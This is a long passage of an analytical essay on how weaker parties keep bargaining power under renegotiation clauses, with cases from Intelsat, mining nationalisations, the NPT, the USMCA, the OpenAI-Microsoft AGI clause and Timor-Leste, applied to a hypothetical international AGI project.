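The new terms also came three years after the interim agreement's target date of 1 January 1970, and the United States kept its majority in the meantime. COMSAT managed the system for nearly 15 years after the original signing. The fallback rule made delay comfortable for the Americans, although it did not let them avoid a settlement.

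### Why the United States gave ground

The other members' strongest source of bargaining power was that a global system needed them. It required ground stations on their territory, which they had to build or at least permit. It also required radio frequencies, which depended on an international body where every country had one vote. Forethought thinks some negotiation was inevitable for these reasons alone. An American victory on paper would also have defeated Intelsat's political purpose of winning goodwill. The weighted votes that protected the United States inside the interim committee did not help it at the conference, where delegates needed a two-thirds majority to change the unresolved parts of the draft.

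By 1969 the Americans also had less reason to keep control. They had wanted it early on mainly to choose the type of satellite, and they already had the geostationary system they preferred, in which satellites stay above the same point on the equator. Intelsat achieved global coverage that year. Giving up their majority in 1964 would have put that coverage at risk, but doing so in the 1970s risked much less. The beneficiaries can gain bargaining power when the stronger party has less to lose by conceding, relative to what it would lose by refusing.

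Washburn's explanation is that COMSAT's managers were forward-looking and saw the change as inevitable, because foreign traffic would grow faster than American traffic and their share of use would decline anyway. He was defending a deal he had negotiated 14 years earlier, and his explanation is incomplete. Under the interim terms, the American share could not fall below 50.6% however the traffic changed. Falling use may have reconciled COMSAT to losing its majority, but only a new agreement could end that majority, and the renegotiation clause had obliged the United States to call the conference that produced one.

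Europe's leverage over regional satellites came partly from a separate negotiation. NASA wanted European money for the programme that would follow the Apollo moon landings. European governments would consider giving up their own rocket to take part, but only if the United States promised to launch their regional satellites. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon*, William Rogers (1971) called this demand the most difficult political issue in the space talks, because such a promise could undermine the single global satellite system.

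The Americans still had the rockets, though, and used that advantage to limit their concession. U. Alexis Johnson (1971), in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, told COMSAT's president that the United States would guarantee launches only for regional systems that two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly had approved. He saw "only the remotest possibility" that a system the United States opposed would get that many votes. Europe won the legal freedom to set up its own satellites before it could launch them without American help. France and Germany launched their first joint communications satellite on an American rocket in 1974, and Europe's own launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979.

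The conference also decided that the assembly's findings on regional systems would be recommendations, with no penalty for ignoring them. This weakened Intelsat's hold over Europe, and it later suited the Americans as well. In 1984 President Reagan allowed American companies to compete with Intelsat. As Washburn noted a year later, the United States could go ahead with the new systems even if the other members, by then more than a hundred, found that these would do Intelsat significant economic harm.

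Intelsat met most of the conditions of the test in the previous section. The clause specified who had to convene the talks and by when, the Europeans could coordinate because they had negotiated together since 1963, and the United States stood to lose something if the talks failed. Bargaining power was the least secure of these conditions, but it lasted because members kept control of their territory and telephone traffic, which the United States still needed.

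### How far the case carries over to AI

In 1964 all the negotiating parties expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. The Europeans accepted poor terms because they expected to be stronger when the talks reopened, and the Americans were willing to trade later influence for early control. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to make this trade over AGI if it expects its dominance to grow. Its allies should then be less willing too, because a promise to renegotiate is worth less to them if they expect to be weaker when the talks begin.

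Satellites also had limited effects on the balance of power. The United States owned most of a telephone network in orbit but still needed British ground stations, and the network did not make the American economy double in size every year. During the 27 months that Intelsat's members spent negotiating, what each would get by walking away barely changed. In an intelligence explosion of the kind MacAskill describes, one side's odds could rise from even to 95% over a negotiation of that length.

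AGI also differs from satellites in its military value. The American vote in Intelsat could fall to 40% without giving foreign governments a veto over American defence, because armed forces had set up their own classified satellite systems. Forethought expects AGI to matter for intelligence analysis, cyber operations, drones and weapons research. The stronger party would lose far more by conceding votes over AGI than over telephone calls, and that loss might grow as the technology improved, instead of shrinking as it did with satellites.

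Two differences favour the allies. AGI could be so valuable that even a small share would be worth a great deal, which makes it easier to find a deal that both sides prefer to none. The United States also depends on allies more than it did in the 1960s, when it did not need foreign satellite technology. Forethought describes the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, as currently irreplaceable parts of the supply chain. This dependence might not last after an agreement, a problem that economists first studied in mining.

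### The obsolescing bargain

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon used the term "obsolescing bargain" for what tends to happen after a foreign company opens a mine in a developing country. Before it invests, the company can take its money elsewhere, nobody knows how good the ore is, and the host government lacks the capital and expertise to mine it, so the government offers generous terms. Once the mine is running, the company cannot move it, the initial risk has passed, and the country's own engineers are learning the business. The government then begins to see the generous terms as a mistake and reopens them.

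Under Nash's rule, each side gets what it could get without a deal plus half the surplus from making one, so the division can change sharply once a project is built. Suppose a mine will earn 100 over its life and cost 40 to build. Before construction, the company can keep its 40 if there is no deal, and the government gets nothing. The surplus is 60, so the company gets 70 and the government gets 30. Once the mine exists, suppose the government could run it alone and earn 50, and the company could recover only 10 by selling equipment or suing. The surplus is now 40, so the government gets 70 and the company gets 30, which is less than it spent on building. A company that foresees this will demand its profits early or refuse to build.

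The nationalisation of Chilean copper fits Vernon's account closely. In the 1960s the government bought stakes in the big mines owned by the American companies Anaconda and Kennecott. In July 1971 Chile's Congress voted unanimously to nationalise the mines. The government then deducted what it considered excess past profits from the compensation, which left the companies with nothing for the largest mines. The political scientist Theodore Moran traced the vote to a long build-up of Chilean expertise and bargaining strength.

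Moran also described how Kennecott had prepared for nationalisation by selling long-term contracts for Chilean copper to customers in Europe and Asia and borrowing from foreign lenders, so that a government that seized the mine would have to deal with all of them. This did not prevent nationalisation, but it made the consequences worse for the government. Kennecott later pursued shipments of Chilean copper through European courts. After the 1973 coup, the military government kept the mines and paid compensation.

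Later research narrowed the theory that bargaining power shifts from foreign companies to host countries over time. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested it on American manufacturers' subsidiaries in developing countries. He found that relative bargaining power affected the terms companies got, but he found no general shift of power to the host. A car maker or a drug company keeps bringing new products, technology and export customers, so the host still needs it years after the factory opens, whereas a mining company delivers most of what it has to offer at the beginning.

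Time alone does not explain the pattern, even for oil and minerals. Expropriations peaked in the mid-1970s and then became rare, although many mines and oilfields were ageing. Governments wanted new investment, had debts to foreign lenders, and signed treaties that let investors take them to international arbitration. Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin found in 2011 that governments were more likely to nationalise oil companies when the oil price was high and political institutions were weak. A high price raises the value of seizing an oilfield, and weak institutions do less to prevent the seizure.

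Venezuela showed in 2007 that the old pattern could return. By then oil was expensive and the companies had already built their heavy-oil projects in the Orinoco belt, and the government demanded majority control. Most of the companies accepted. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips refused and lost their assets. In 2019 arbitrators ordered Venezuela to pay ConocoPhillips more than $8 billion, but the companies' legal rights had not kept them in the oilfields.

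The evidence therefore supports a conditional version of Vernon's claim. A party loses leverage once it has delivered its contribution, unless the other side still needs what it provides. Intelsat's members kept their leverage because their ground stations and traffic were still needed every day.

Countries that help build AGI could resemble either the mining company or the host state, depending on what they contribute. Those that supply money and staff for the first data centres are like the company, and those with the data centres on their soil are like the state. Chips are an intermediate case. Developers need new ones as long as the technology keeps improving, but Forethought notes that American dependence on Taiwan and the Netherlands could end if the United States built its own industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. That dependence might already be over by the deadline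 in MacAskill's draft. The founders would probably have had the most leverage before they signed.

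## What happens when talks fail

If the founders of MacAskill's project would have the most leverage before they signed, they could use it to write the fallback rule, which sets what happens if later talks fail. A right to meet gives beneficiaries a hearing, but the fallback rule often matters more because it determines what the stronger party loses by conceding nothing.

### The reversion point

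*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) uses a model of a town budget to work out how much a fallback can matter. An official, such as a school superintendent, proposes a budget, and residents can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the law sets the town's spending, which might be last year's amount or nothing. The model assumes that the official wants the largest budget a majority will accept. *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1979) uses the term "reversion point" for the spending that follows a "no" vote.

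Suppose the decisive voter would ideally spend 100 and dislikes overspending and underspending equally. If the reversion point is 80, she will accept any budget up to 120, because 120 is no further from her ideal than 80 is. If it is 40, the official can get 160. If a "no" vote would close the schools, the reversion point is 0 and the official can get 200, twice what she wants, even though she has the same right to vote in all three cases.

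This led Romer and Rosenthal to doubt the value of sunset laws, which end a government programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. Congress was then considering a bill to review federal programmes from scratch at least every five years. They argued that, for programmes most legislators could not bear to lose, a fallback of zero would strengthen the agency that proposes the budget, and a fallback above zero would restrain it better.

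Oregon provided a test of the model because state law tied each school district's reversion point, or fallback budget, to its 1916 tax base. Similar districts therefore had very different reversion points for reasons unrelated to their current needs. Romer and Rosenthal's later work on those districts broadly supported the prediction that a lower reversion point leads to higher spending.

In most renegotiations the other side can make a counter-offer, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. In the school example, each one-point drop in the reversion point adds a full point of spending the voter does not want. Under Nash's bargaining rule, each one-point drop in a beneficiary's walk-away payoff lowers its final payoff by half a point. The take-it-or-leave-it model fits better when only the stronger party has the expertise to draft a workable text.

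### Whom delay favours

A party that can accept the fallback can let the talks drag on. The kind of revision right determines which party that is.

| Revision right | If the parties agree nothing | Whom delay favours |
|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Old terms continue | Whoever prefers the old terms |
| Fixed term | Old terms continue until the end date, then lapse | Whoever would lose less from a lapse |
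| Trigger | Old terms continue until someone certifies the event | Whoever would lose by certification |

A review clause usually suits the stronger party, since it had the most influence over the old terms. But a weaker side that won good terms early and expects to lose ground may want those terms to continue for as long as possible. Under a fixed term, the end date puts pressure on both sides, but more on the one that depends more on the agreement. Under a trigger clause, the party that would lose if the trigger event were certified benefits from every month of dispute over whether it has happened.

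### The Non-Proliferation Treaty's renewal in 1995

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is an unequal bargain. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but could keep their weapons in the meantime. The other members promised never to acquire any. The American and Soviet drafts of 1967 had no end date. Italy, West Germany and others objected to giving up the weapons for ever, and the final text provided for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority of members would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

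States without nuclear weapons would hold almost all the votes at that conference. They could not end the treaty at once, but they could have renewed it for only a few years, or for 25 years at a time, and demanded progress on disarmament before each renewal. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states favoured renewable 25-year periods.

Concessions came shortly before the decision, as one would expect if the threat of a short renewal was working. In January 1995 the United States extended its moratorium on nuclear testing and dropped its demand for a special right to leave a future test-ban treaty after ten years. In April, days before the conference opened, the five nuclear powers renewed their promises not to use nuclear weapons against members that had none, though most of the promises had exceptions.

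On 11 May 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent without a vote. In return they received a package of political commitments with no penalty for breaking them.

| Commitment in 1995 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996 | Finished on time, but never in force, because several states whose ratification it needs, including the United States and China, have not ratified it |
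| Early talks on a ban on producing fissile material for weapons | No treaty, and no sustained negotiations |
| Systematic efforts to cut nuclear arsenals | World stockpiles fell from roughly 40,000 warheads to about 12,000, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals has expired |
| Efforts towards a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | No such zone; a conference planned for 2012 never met |
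| Stronger reviews every five years | Reviews took place, with the 2020 one delayed to 2022, but most ended without an agreed document |

The package also called for "utmost restraint" on testing until the ban took effect. China tested a weapon four days after the extension. The next month France announced a new series of tests, though it later closed its test site and ratified the ban.

### Did the extension cause the deadlock?

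The members have failed to agree on a final document at three review conferences in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

In 2026 the sticking point was a sentence stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. On 22 May, after four weeks of talks, the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the draft forward.

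One explanation is that the states without nuclear weapons used up their leverage in 1995. They gave up a decision that a majority could make and kept reviews that require consensus, which any one member can block. If a review fails, the treaty continues and the nuclear powers are still permitted to keep their weapons for now. The concessions just before the extension and the tests just after it fit this account.

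Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026 to deadlock over a single regional issue each time, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. His explanation fits 2022 well, because Russia was fighting a war over Ukraine and it is hard to see what the other members could have obtained from it by threatening not to renew the treaty. It fits 2015 less well, because the Middle East zone was part of the deal that secured the 1995 extension. It also fits 2026 less well, because Viet mentioned difficulties with more than one section of the draft. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

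The longer record counts against a simple version of the lost-leverage account. The reviews of 1980 and 1990 also failed to produce a final declaration, even though the renewal decision was still to come. The first review after the extension, in 2000, succeeded, and the nuclear powers gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals. The 2010 review also produced an agreed plan. Two of the four reviews before 1995 produced an agreed document, as did two of the six since. With so few conferences, the difference could easily be chance.

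However, a final document is a poor measure of leverage, because the nuclear powers give up little by signing one. In 2000 they agreed to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and two years later the United States left it. The lost-leverage account is more convincing on compliance, because since 1995 the other members have had no scheduled decision they could withhold when the nuclear powers broke a promise.

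States without nuclear weapons probably gave up only modest leverage by agreeing to extend the NPT indefinitely. Most of them wanted the treaty to last because it also restrained their neighbours, so a lapse would have hurt them at least as much as the nuclear powers. They were like the voter in Romer and Rosenthal's model who must approve a school budget or see the schools close. Canada had gathered more than 100 co-sponsors for indefinite extension, a majority of the members, before the conference ended.

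Individual members can still leave on three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, but leaving does little for a state that wants disarmament. In 2017, many such states negotiated a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

### The USMCA's ten-year warning

The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA) has an end date and scheduled reviews, which the United States, the strongest party, wanted. In the original talks, it proposed that the agreement end every five years unless all three governments renewed it. Brookings recounts that Canada, Mexico and much of American business opposed this because it would keep investors permanently uncertain. The compromise was a 16-year term with a joint review in the sixth year. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA Joint Review* (2026) describes this as the first clause of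 its kind in an American free trade agreement.

When the United States declined a new term at the July 2026 review, the agreement moved to yearly reviews, and its existing rules remain in force until 2036. Under its *Final Provisions* (2023), any country, including the United States, could leave on six months' notice before the review and still can.

The compromise protected Canada and Mexico better than the five-year proposal would have. Under that proposal, an agreement that began in July 2020 would have lapsed in July 2025 unless Washington had agreed to renew it. The compromise gives ten years' warning, which makes the threat of expiry much weaker. For a company that discounts future income at 8% a year, a permanent loss that begins in ten years has 46% of the present value of one that begins today. But the figure rises with each year that passes without an extension, to 68% at the 2031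 review and 93% at the 2035 review. Canada and Mexico send most of their exports to the United States, so this pressure will affect them much more than it affects the United States.

If talks fail, the USMCA's old terms continue, but they are worth less than the text suggests. They do not stop an American president from imposing tariffs under other laws, according to the Atlantic Council's *In renegotiating the USMCA, Mexico should neither rush nor stall*. Mendoza (2026) reports in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* that the United States now charges 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods. The United States can therefore keep the agreement and still make failed talks worse for Canada.

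The two smaller countries, Mexico and Canada, have bargained largely on their own. The United States had already held two rounds of talks with Mexico when it refused the extension, but had not begun talks with Canada, according to Xinhua's *U.S. leaves USMCA renewal on hold, remains open to Mexico, Canada talks* (2026). By September Mexico was close to an interim deal. Baker Pineda (2026), in *What Would an Interim U.S.-Mexico Trade Deal Actually Involve?*, warned that Mexico's concessions in return for lower tariffs could set the baseline for all of North America.

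Canada held out longer. Prime Minister Mark Carney described the negotiations as "two steps forward, one step back" (Percival, 2026, *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact*). The same week, he agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to ease trade restrictions between their countries, which gives Canada a slightly better alternative to a deal with Washington. By late November, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, thought an agreement was fairly close, though some American tariffs could remain in place (Percival, 2026, *Trump administration signals opening for Canada trade deal*). In early December, he suggested that all three countries might reach an interim deal at the G20 summit (EconoTimes, 2026, *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20*).

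The United States has gained more from the review so far than Canada or Mexico. It has kept its tariffs, drawn both neighbours into talks on its own complaints and given up nothing it had before July. *USMCA and Politics*, published by the Washington trade association WITA, argues that the administration has little reason to finish the review, since leaving it open makes it easier to extract concessions later. This is an interpretation of the administration's motives, and a deal at the G20 would be evidence against it.

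It is also unclear how much the review clause contributed. The trade pact that preceded the USMCA had no end date, yet in 2017 and 2018 the United States forced its partners to renegotiate it by threatening to withdraw and by imposing tariffs on their steel and aluminium. Tariffs were probably the main source of pressure again in 2026, while the clause supplied a date and a formal reason to keep the agreement's future uncertain. Brookings considers the review a procedural success that drifted into disputes over migration, drugs and tariffs, and recommends confining future reviews to the agreement itself. Canada and Mexico would presumably welcome that, but the United States would lose leverage, and the clause does not require it to accept such a limit.

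### A trigger that OpenAI never used

OpenAI originally had the right to end Microsoft's access to later models by declaring AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In December 2024, the news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies also tied AGI to systems capable of earning about $100 billion in profits for OpenAI's early investors.

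Microsoft kept its access as long as nobody declared AGI, so delay favoured it, and a dispute over the definition would have prolonged the delay. But the possibility of a declaration still worried the company, which was building its products on OpenAI's models. News reports in mid-2025 described Microsoft pressing OpenAI to give up the clause.

By then OpenAI faced a deadline that Microsoft did not. It needed Microsoft's consent to restructure as a more conventional company, and if it did not restructure by the end of 2025, SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut a planned investment of up to $40 billion to as little as $20 billion. In October 2025 Microsoft gave its consent in an agreement that also greatly reduced what the trigger could do.

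| | Original clause | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI has arrived | OpenAI's board | An independent expert panel, after OpenAI declares it | No longer relevant to the licence or payments |
| Microsoft's access to later models | Ends with AGI | Runs through 2032, including models built after AGI | Runs through 2032 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Tied to the pre-AGI partnership | Continue until the panel confirms AGI | Run through 2030 |

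The panel would have been neutral, but it would have decided a much less important question. Even if it had confirmed AGI the next day, Microsoft would have kept its access to the models for seven years. It would mainly have lost its share of OpenAI's revenue and its rights to confidential research methods. OpenAI had not used the trigger when the companies dropped it six months later.

OpenAI was short of time when it traded the clause away, whatever it gained in return. Its charter says AGI should benefit all of humanity. If the clause was meant to keep AGI out of one company's commercial control, its intended beneficiaries were not represented in the talks that removed it.

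### Racing before the date

A fixed term avoids some of these problems, since nobody can dispute the date, but it gives the parties time to prepare. Forethought considers a deal between great powers that would divide only the resources likely to be useful in the next 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. This limits the damage from a bad first agreement. But whoever is stronger when the term ends will get a better deal next time, and if both sides know this, they may race to gain strength before then and wreck the agreement early.

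The previous section's example of two powers dividing 10,000 units of resources shows why the race is hard to avoid. If each side has an even chance of winning without a deal at renewal, each gets 5,000. If one side has raised its chance to 80%, it gets 7,850 and the other gets 2,150. Suppose a research programme that raises one side's chance that far costs 1,000 units, and that two such programmes cancel out.

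| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 5,000 | 2,150 |
| You race | 6,850 | 4,000 |

Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 4,000 instead of 5,000. This holds for any cost below 2,850. The race may also start long before the end date. If each side expects the other to break the agreement's limits in the last year, neither has much reason to respect them the year before.

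The argument is weaker where each side can watch the other and respond before a lead becomes decisive, or where some terms outlast the end date. Arms control provides mixed evidence. The United States and Russia respected New START's warhead limits for most of its life, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. Russia did so during the war in Ukraine, so the suspension is weak evidence about the effect of the end date.

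### Investing less before the next round

An approaching negotiation can also discourage useful investment. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) presents a model in which countries agree on emissions caps, but each decides alone how much to spend on green technology. A country with many wind farms can cut emissions cheaply, so the others will press it to accept a lower cap in the next talks, while a country with few can hold out for a higher cap because its cuts are expensive. A country that expects new talks soon therefore builds less. It also builds less because it expects the agreement to solve part of the climate problem, which makes its own technology less valuable.

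The lost investment can outweigh the gains from lower emissions, leaving every country worse off than it would be with no agreements at all. In the model's units, this happens with repeated short agreements when

*k* > (1 − *δq*) × *n* / (*n* − 1),

where *k* is the cost of a unit of technology, *n* is the number of countries, *q* is the share of the technology that survives to the next period and *δ* is the weight that countries give that period. With two countries and technology that does not last, *k* must exceed 2. With 20 countries and *δq* at 0.8, it need only exceed about 0.21. Short agreements do the most harm when many countries take part and the technology is durable.

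The countries would gain if they could promise beforehand never to hold such talks. This is a commitment problem, because once they have made their investments, all of them benefit from negotiating.

Longer agreements encourage investment, because a country keeps the full benefit of its investment when the caps cover many years. In the simplest version of the model, it invests the efficient amount until the last period, just before the next talks. Harstad concludes that a short agreement needs stricter caps than a long one, because strict caps force countries to invest anyway. He does not recommend permanent agreements, since nobody knows what the right caps will be several decades from now. Governments have differed over the best length. The first commitment period of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, lasted five years and the second eight, and countries update their pledges under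 the 2015 Paris Agreement every five years.

There is little evidence outside the model. Harstad relies on theory partly because there have been only two global climate agreements. He cites a 2008 newspaper report in which leaders seeking concessions complained that Denmark had an advantage because it already used more renewable energy. The report shows that governments make this argument in negotiations, but not that any of them cut investment because of it. Short agreements may also have a benefit. In Harstad's model, members of a small coalition prefer a short agreement in the hope that others will join later, and the prospect of this costly arrangement makes staying out less attractive.

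AI would change which investments suffer. In the model, green technology weakens a country's bargaining position because it makes concessions easier, whereas more capable AI would strengthen it. As an end date approached, members of an AI project might race each other by spending more on their own national systems, while underinvesting in anything that made them dependent on the joint one, such as specialised chip factories or shared data centres.

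### A fallback that protects the beneficiaries

A protective fallback makes failed talks worse for the stronger party than for the beneficiaries. Simply continuing the agreement or letting it expire does not reliably do this. Drafters can set a different fallback for each term, so that if talks fail, the beneficiaries' safeguards, payments and access to information could continue while the stronger party's special privileges were reduced.

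Intelsat's interim agreement could have worked this way. Suppose it had cut the American share of the votes by five percentage points for each year that the interim terms ran past their target date of 1 January 1970. Even if the American share had still been at its original 61% in 1970, it would have fallen to 46% by January 1973, a month before the definitive terms took effect. The prospect of losing votes would have given the Americans a reason to hurry.

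A gradual change of this kind also makes a temporary lead on any one day matter less than it would with a single end date, and it gives companies time to adjust. The change must happen automatically. If a legislature or board has to act before the fallback applies, the stronger party can block it by doing nothing, as Oklahoma's legislature did with its constitutional vote.

If the fallback is so generous that the beneficiaries prefer it to any reasonable deal, they will become the ones who stall. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, spending stays at the reversion point when that point is above the voter's ideal. The best fallback is therefore one that the beneficiaries can tolerate but would still trade for something better.

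The stronger party can foresee this and may refuse to sign, as happened during Britain's departure from the European Union. The withdrawal agreement of 2018 contained a "backstop" to prevent border checks between Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland. If later talks produced no better solution, the whole United Kingdom would stay in a customs arrangement that it could not leave without the EU's consent. This protected Ireland well, because Britain would gain nothing by delaying. Many British MPs objected to the backstop for that reason, and the House of Commons rejected the agreement three times in early 2019. The version Parliament eventually accepted replaced the backstop with special rules for Northern Ireland alone, which its assembly votes on periodically.

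Weaker parties therefore have to make concessions to get a protective fallback, and they are best placed to do so while the stronger party still needs their signature. The fallback must also still work after the balance of power has shifted. A rule that reduces the stronger party's votes is of little use if that party controls the data centres and can ignore the vote. The fallback is more reliable if it works through something the weaker parties already hold, so that the stronger party needs their cooperation to go on as before.

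## Information about when to revise and what to ask for

Beneficiaries who hold something the stronger party needs can still get little from a revision right if they use it at the wrong time or ask for the wrong thing. They need to know whether conditions have changed enough to justify reopening the agreement, what the asset is now worth, and what the other side would accept. The stronger party usually learns sooner that conditions have changed and what the asset is worth, because it runs the asset.

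Beneficiaries who miss a change in conditions lose time, and if the review date is fixed they may lose a whole round of talks. The other gaps in their knowledge lower the price they get. In the earlier example of two parties dividing 100, Nash's rule gives the beneficiary 45, but both sides gain from any split that gives it between 30 and 60. If the stronger party finds out that the beneficiary would settle for 31, and hides its own limit, it can hold out for the other 69. If the asset has doubled in value to 200 and only the stronger party knows, the beneficiary will think 45 is fair, although Nash's rule would now give it 95.

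### Why equal rules favour the experienced side

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the American legal scholar Marc Galanter asked why a legal system that applies the same rules to everyone so often favours the same kinds of party. He distinguished litigants by how often they go to court. "Repeat players", such as insurance companies and prosecutors, handle many similar cases and have little at stake in any one. "One-shotters", such as the victim of a car crash or a couple getting divorced, rarely go to court, and the result may change their lives.

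Some of the repeat player's advantages come from knowledge. It has been through similar disputes before, so it can write the contract and keep its records with the next dispute in mind. It employs specialists, who can tell which rules officials will enforce and which are only symbolic.

Other advantages come from scale. A repeat player can risk losing a case, and it has a reputation as a tough bargainer to protect, which makes its refusals believable. It can settle the cases it expects to lose and fight the ones likely to produce a useful precedent. Galanter cites research on car manufacturers, which could afford to spend $40,000 worth of lawyers' time on a dealer's claim they could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide their later disputes with other dealers. These advantages don't depend on a biased judge, and Galanter concluded that a formally neutral system can preserve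 and even increase the advantages some parties already have.

His figures for the US government show how this works. The government took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. In the mid-1960s it won 56% of the cases its opponents appealed, although respondents overall won only about a third. Part of that gap is probably because its opponents appealed weaker cases, but choosing cases well is one of the advantages Galanter had in mind.

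According to *The Two Motifs of Why the Haves Come Out Ahead*, many later studies have confirmed that repeat players do better. Much of this research compares organisations with individuals, which makes it hard to separate the effect of experience from that of money. *'To Have and Have Not'*, which uses historical records of litigants' wealth, found that repeat players tended to be richer.

Many beneficiaries of a revision right are in the one-shotter's position, because a treaty may allow one renegotiation in a generation, while a large state's officials are always negotiating something. Galanter saw that one-shotters who will never deal with an opponent again can fight as hard as they like without fear of reprisal, which gives them an advantage if they can do real damage and convince the other side that they would. One-shotters can also organise and act together as a repeat player, if they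 can coordinate, or someone else can supply the knowledge they lack.

### Timor-Leste and the 50-year postponement

Timor-Leste was close to a one-shotter in its dispute with Australia over the oil and gas beneath the sea between them. Australia had been negotiating over that seabed since the early 1970s, first with Indonesia, which occupied Timor-Leste from 1975 to 1999. Timor-Leste signed its own first treaty with Australia on 20 May 2002, the day it regained independence. It also had far more at stake, as its petroleum fund supplied 82% of the government's budget in 2016.

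The 2002 treaty set up a joint petroleum area and gave Timor-Leste 90% of the revenue from it until the two countries agreed a permanent boundary. However, it placed only 20.1% of the largest known gas resource, Greater Sunrise, inside that area, so Timor-Leste would have received about 18% of the revenue from those fields. Boundary talks began in 2003 but turned into talks about money. *Report and Recommendations of the Compulsory Conciliation Commission* (Timor Sea Conciliation Commission, 2018) reports that in January 2006 the two governments agreed to share the Greater Sunrise revenue equally and put off the boundary question for 50 years. The agreement nearly tripled Timor-Leste's share of that revenue, but Timor-Leste gave up the chance to ask for more until the 2050s.

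In 2013 Timor-Leste's government accused Australia of having bugged its cabinet room in Dili during the negotiations. Its main source was a former Australian intelligence officer known in the press as Witness K. It alleged that in 2004 Australian agents posed as workers on an aid project to renovate the building and hid listening devices in the walls. Australia has neither confirmed nor denied this. It later prosecuted Witness K, who pleaded guilty to conspiring to reveal secret information and received a suspended sentence in 2021. The next year it dropped its case against Bernard Collaery, a Canberra lawyer who had advised Timor-Leste.

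If the allegation is true, Australia could have learned which terms the Timorese ministers would accept, while they knew nothing comparable about Australia. Nobody can say how much this would have cost Timor-Leste. The country eventually won better terms than those of 2006, but by then much else had changed.

Timor-Leste already had a right to end the 2006 treaty. Either side could do so on three months' notice if nobody had approved a plan for developing Greater Sunrise within six years. That condition was met in February 2013, but Timor-Leste waited almost four more years to use the right. Leaving would, on its own, have cut its share of Greater Sunrise from 50% back to about 18%, and Australia could still have refused to discuss a boundary. Australia had withdrawn from the binding settlement of maritime boundary disputes by international courts two months before Timorese independence.

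The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea offers a weaker procedure for such cases, compulsory conciliation, in which a state has to take part but can reject the result. Timor-Leste joined the convention in 2013 and in April 2016 became the first country to use the procedure. Australia objected that the five commissioners had no authority to hear the dispute, and they rejected the objection that September. That was the only decision the commissioners could make that bound the parties.

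A month later the commissioners proposed that Timor-Leste end the 2006 treaty and withdraw two arbitration cases, and that both countries commit to negotiating a permanent boundary. Australia declined to end the treaty jointly but accepted that Timor-Leste could end it alone. The two governments agreed on a boundary in August 2017 and signed the treaty in March 2018. Much of the boundary runs roughly midway between the two coasts. Timor-Leste will receive 70% of the government revenue from Greater Sunrise if the gas comes ashore there, or 80% if it goes to Australia.

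### What information, law and publicity each did

The bugging allegation gave Timor-Leste a reason to reopen the agreement and a legal argument, because the Vienna Convention allows a state to contest a treaty it signed as a result of another party's fraud. Timor-Leste took this argument to arbitration in April 2013, but the arbitrators never ruled on it. The case had practical value mainly because Timor-Leste could offer to drop it. The commissioners thought that the 2006 treaty and the pending arbitrations kept both sides focused on the past, and that removing them changed the tone of the talks.

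Legal procedure probably contributed most, since it meant Australia could no longer refuse to talk. The law on boundaries also helped Timor-Leste estimate what it could reasonably ask for. Australia had once relied on the shape of the seabed to claim a line much closer to Timor. In 1985, however, the International Court of Justice held that geology was irrelevant where opposite coasts lie less than 400 nautical miles apart, and the coasts of Australia and Timor-Leste are about 243 apart. A court would probably have started from a line halfway between them. Timor-Leste could learn this from published judgments, without access to Australia's files.

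It is harder to show that publicity affected the result. The commission webcast its opening session, which it understood was also shown live on Timorese television. Australia's main opposition party had promised earlier that year to settle the boundary, and the government was urging China to respect a ruling on the South China Sea, so it would have been awkward for Australia to refuse to take part. Once talks began, the commissioners held them in private and asked both governments not to use public statements as pressure. They attributed the agreement to trust, a broad agenda, their own proposals and constant informal contact. However, they were assessing their own work, and their report disclosed only what both governments had agreed to reveal.

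The commissioners also helped each government learn what the other would accept, which is the hardest thing to find out. They held most meetings with one government at a time, kept no formal record, and passed on what a government told them only with its permission. This let them look for terms that both sides might accept without revealing the least that either would settle for. Australia and Timor-Leste had failed for years to find such terms on their own.

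### What experiments on unequal AI negotiators found

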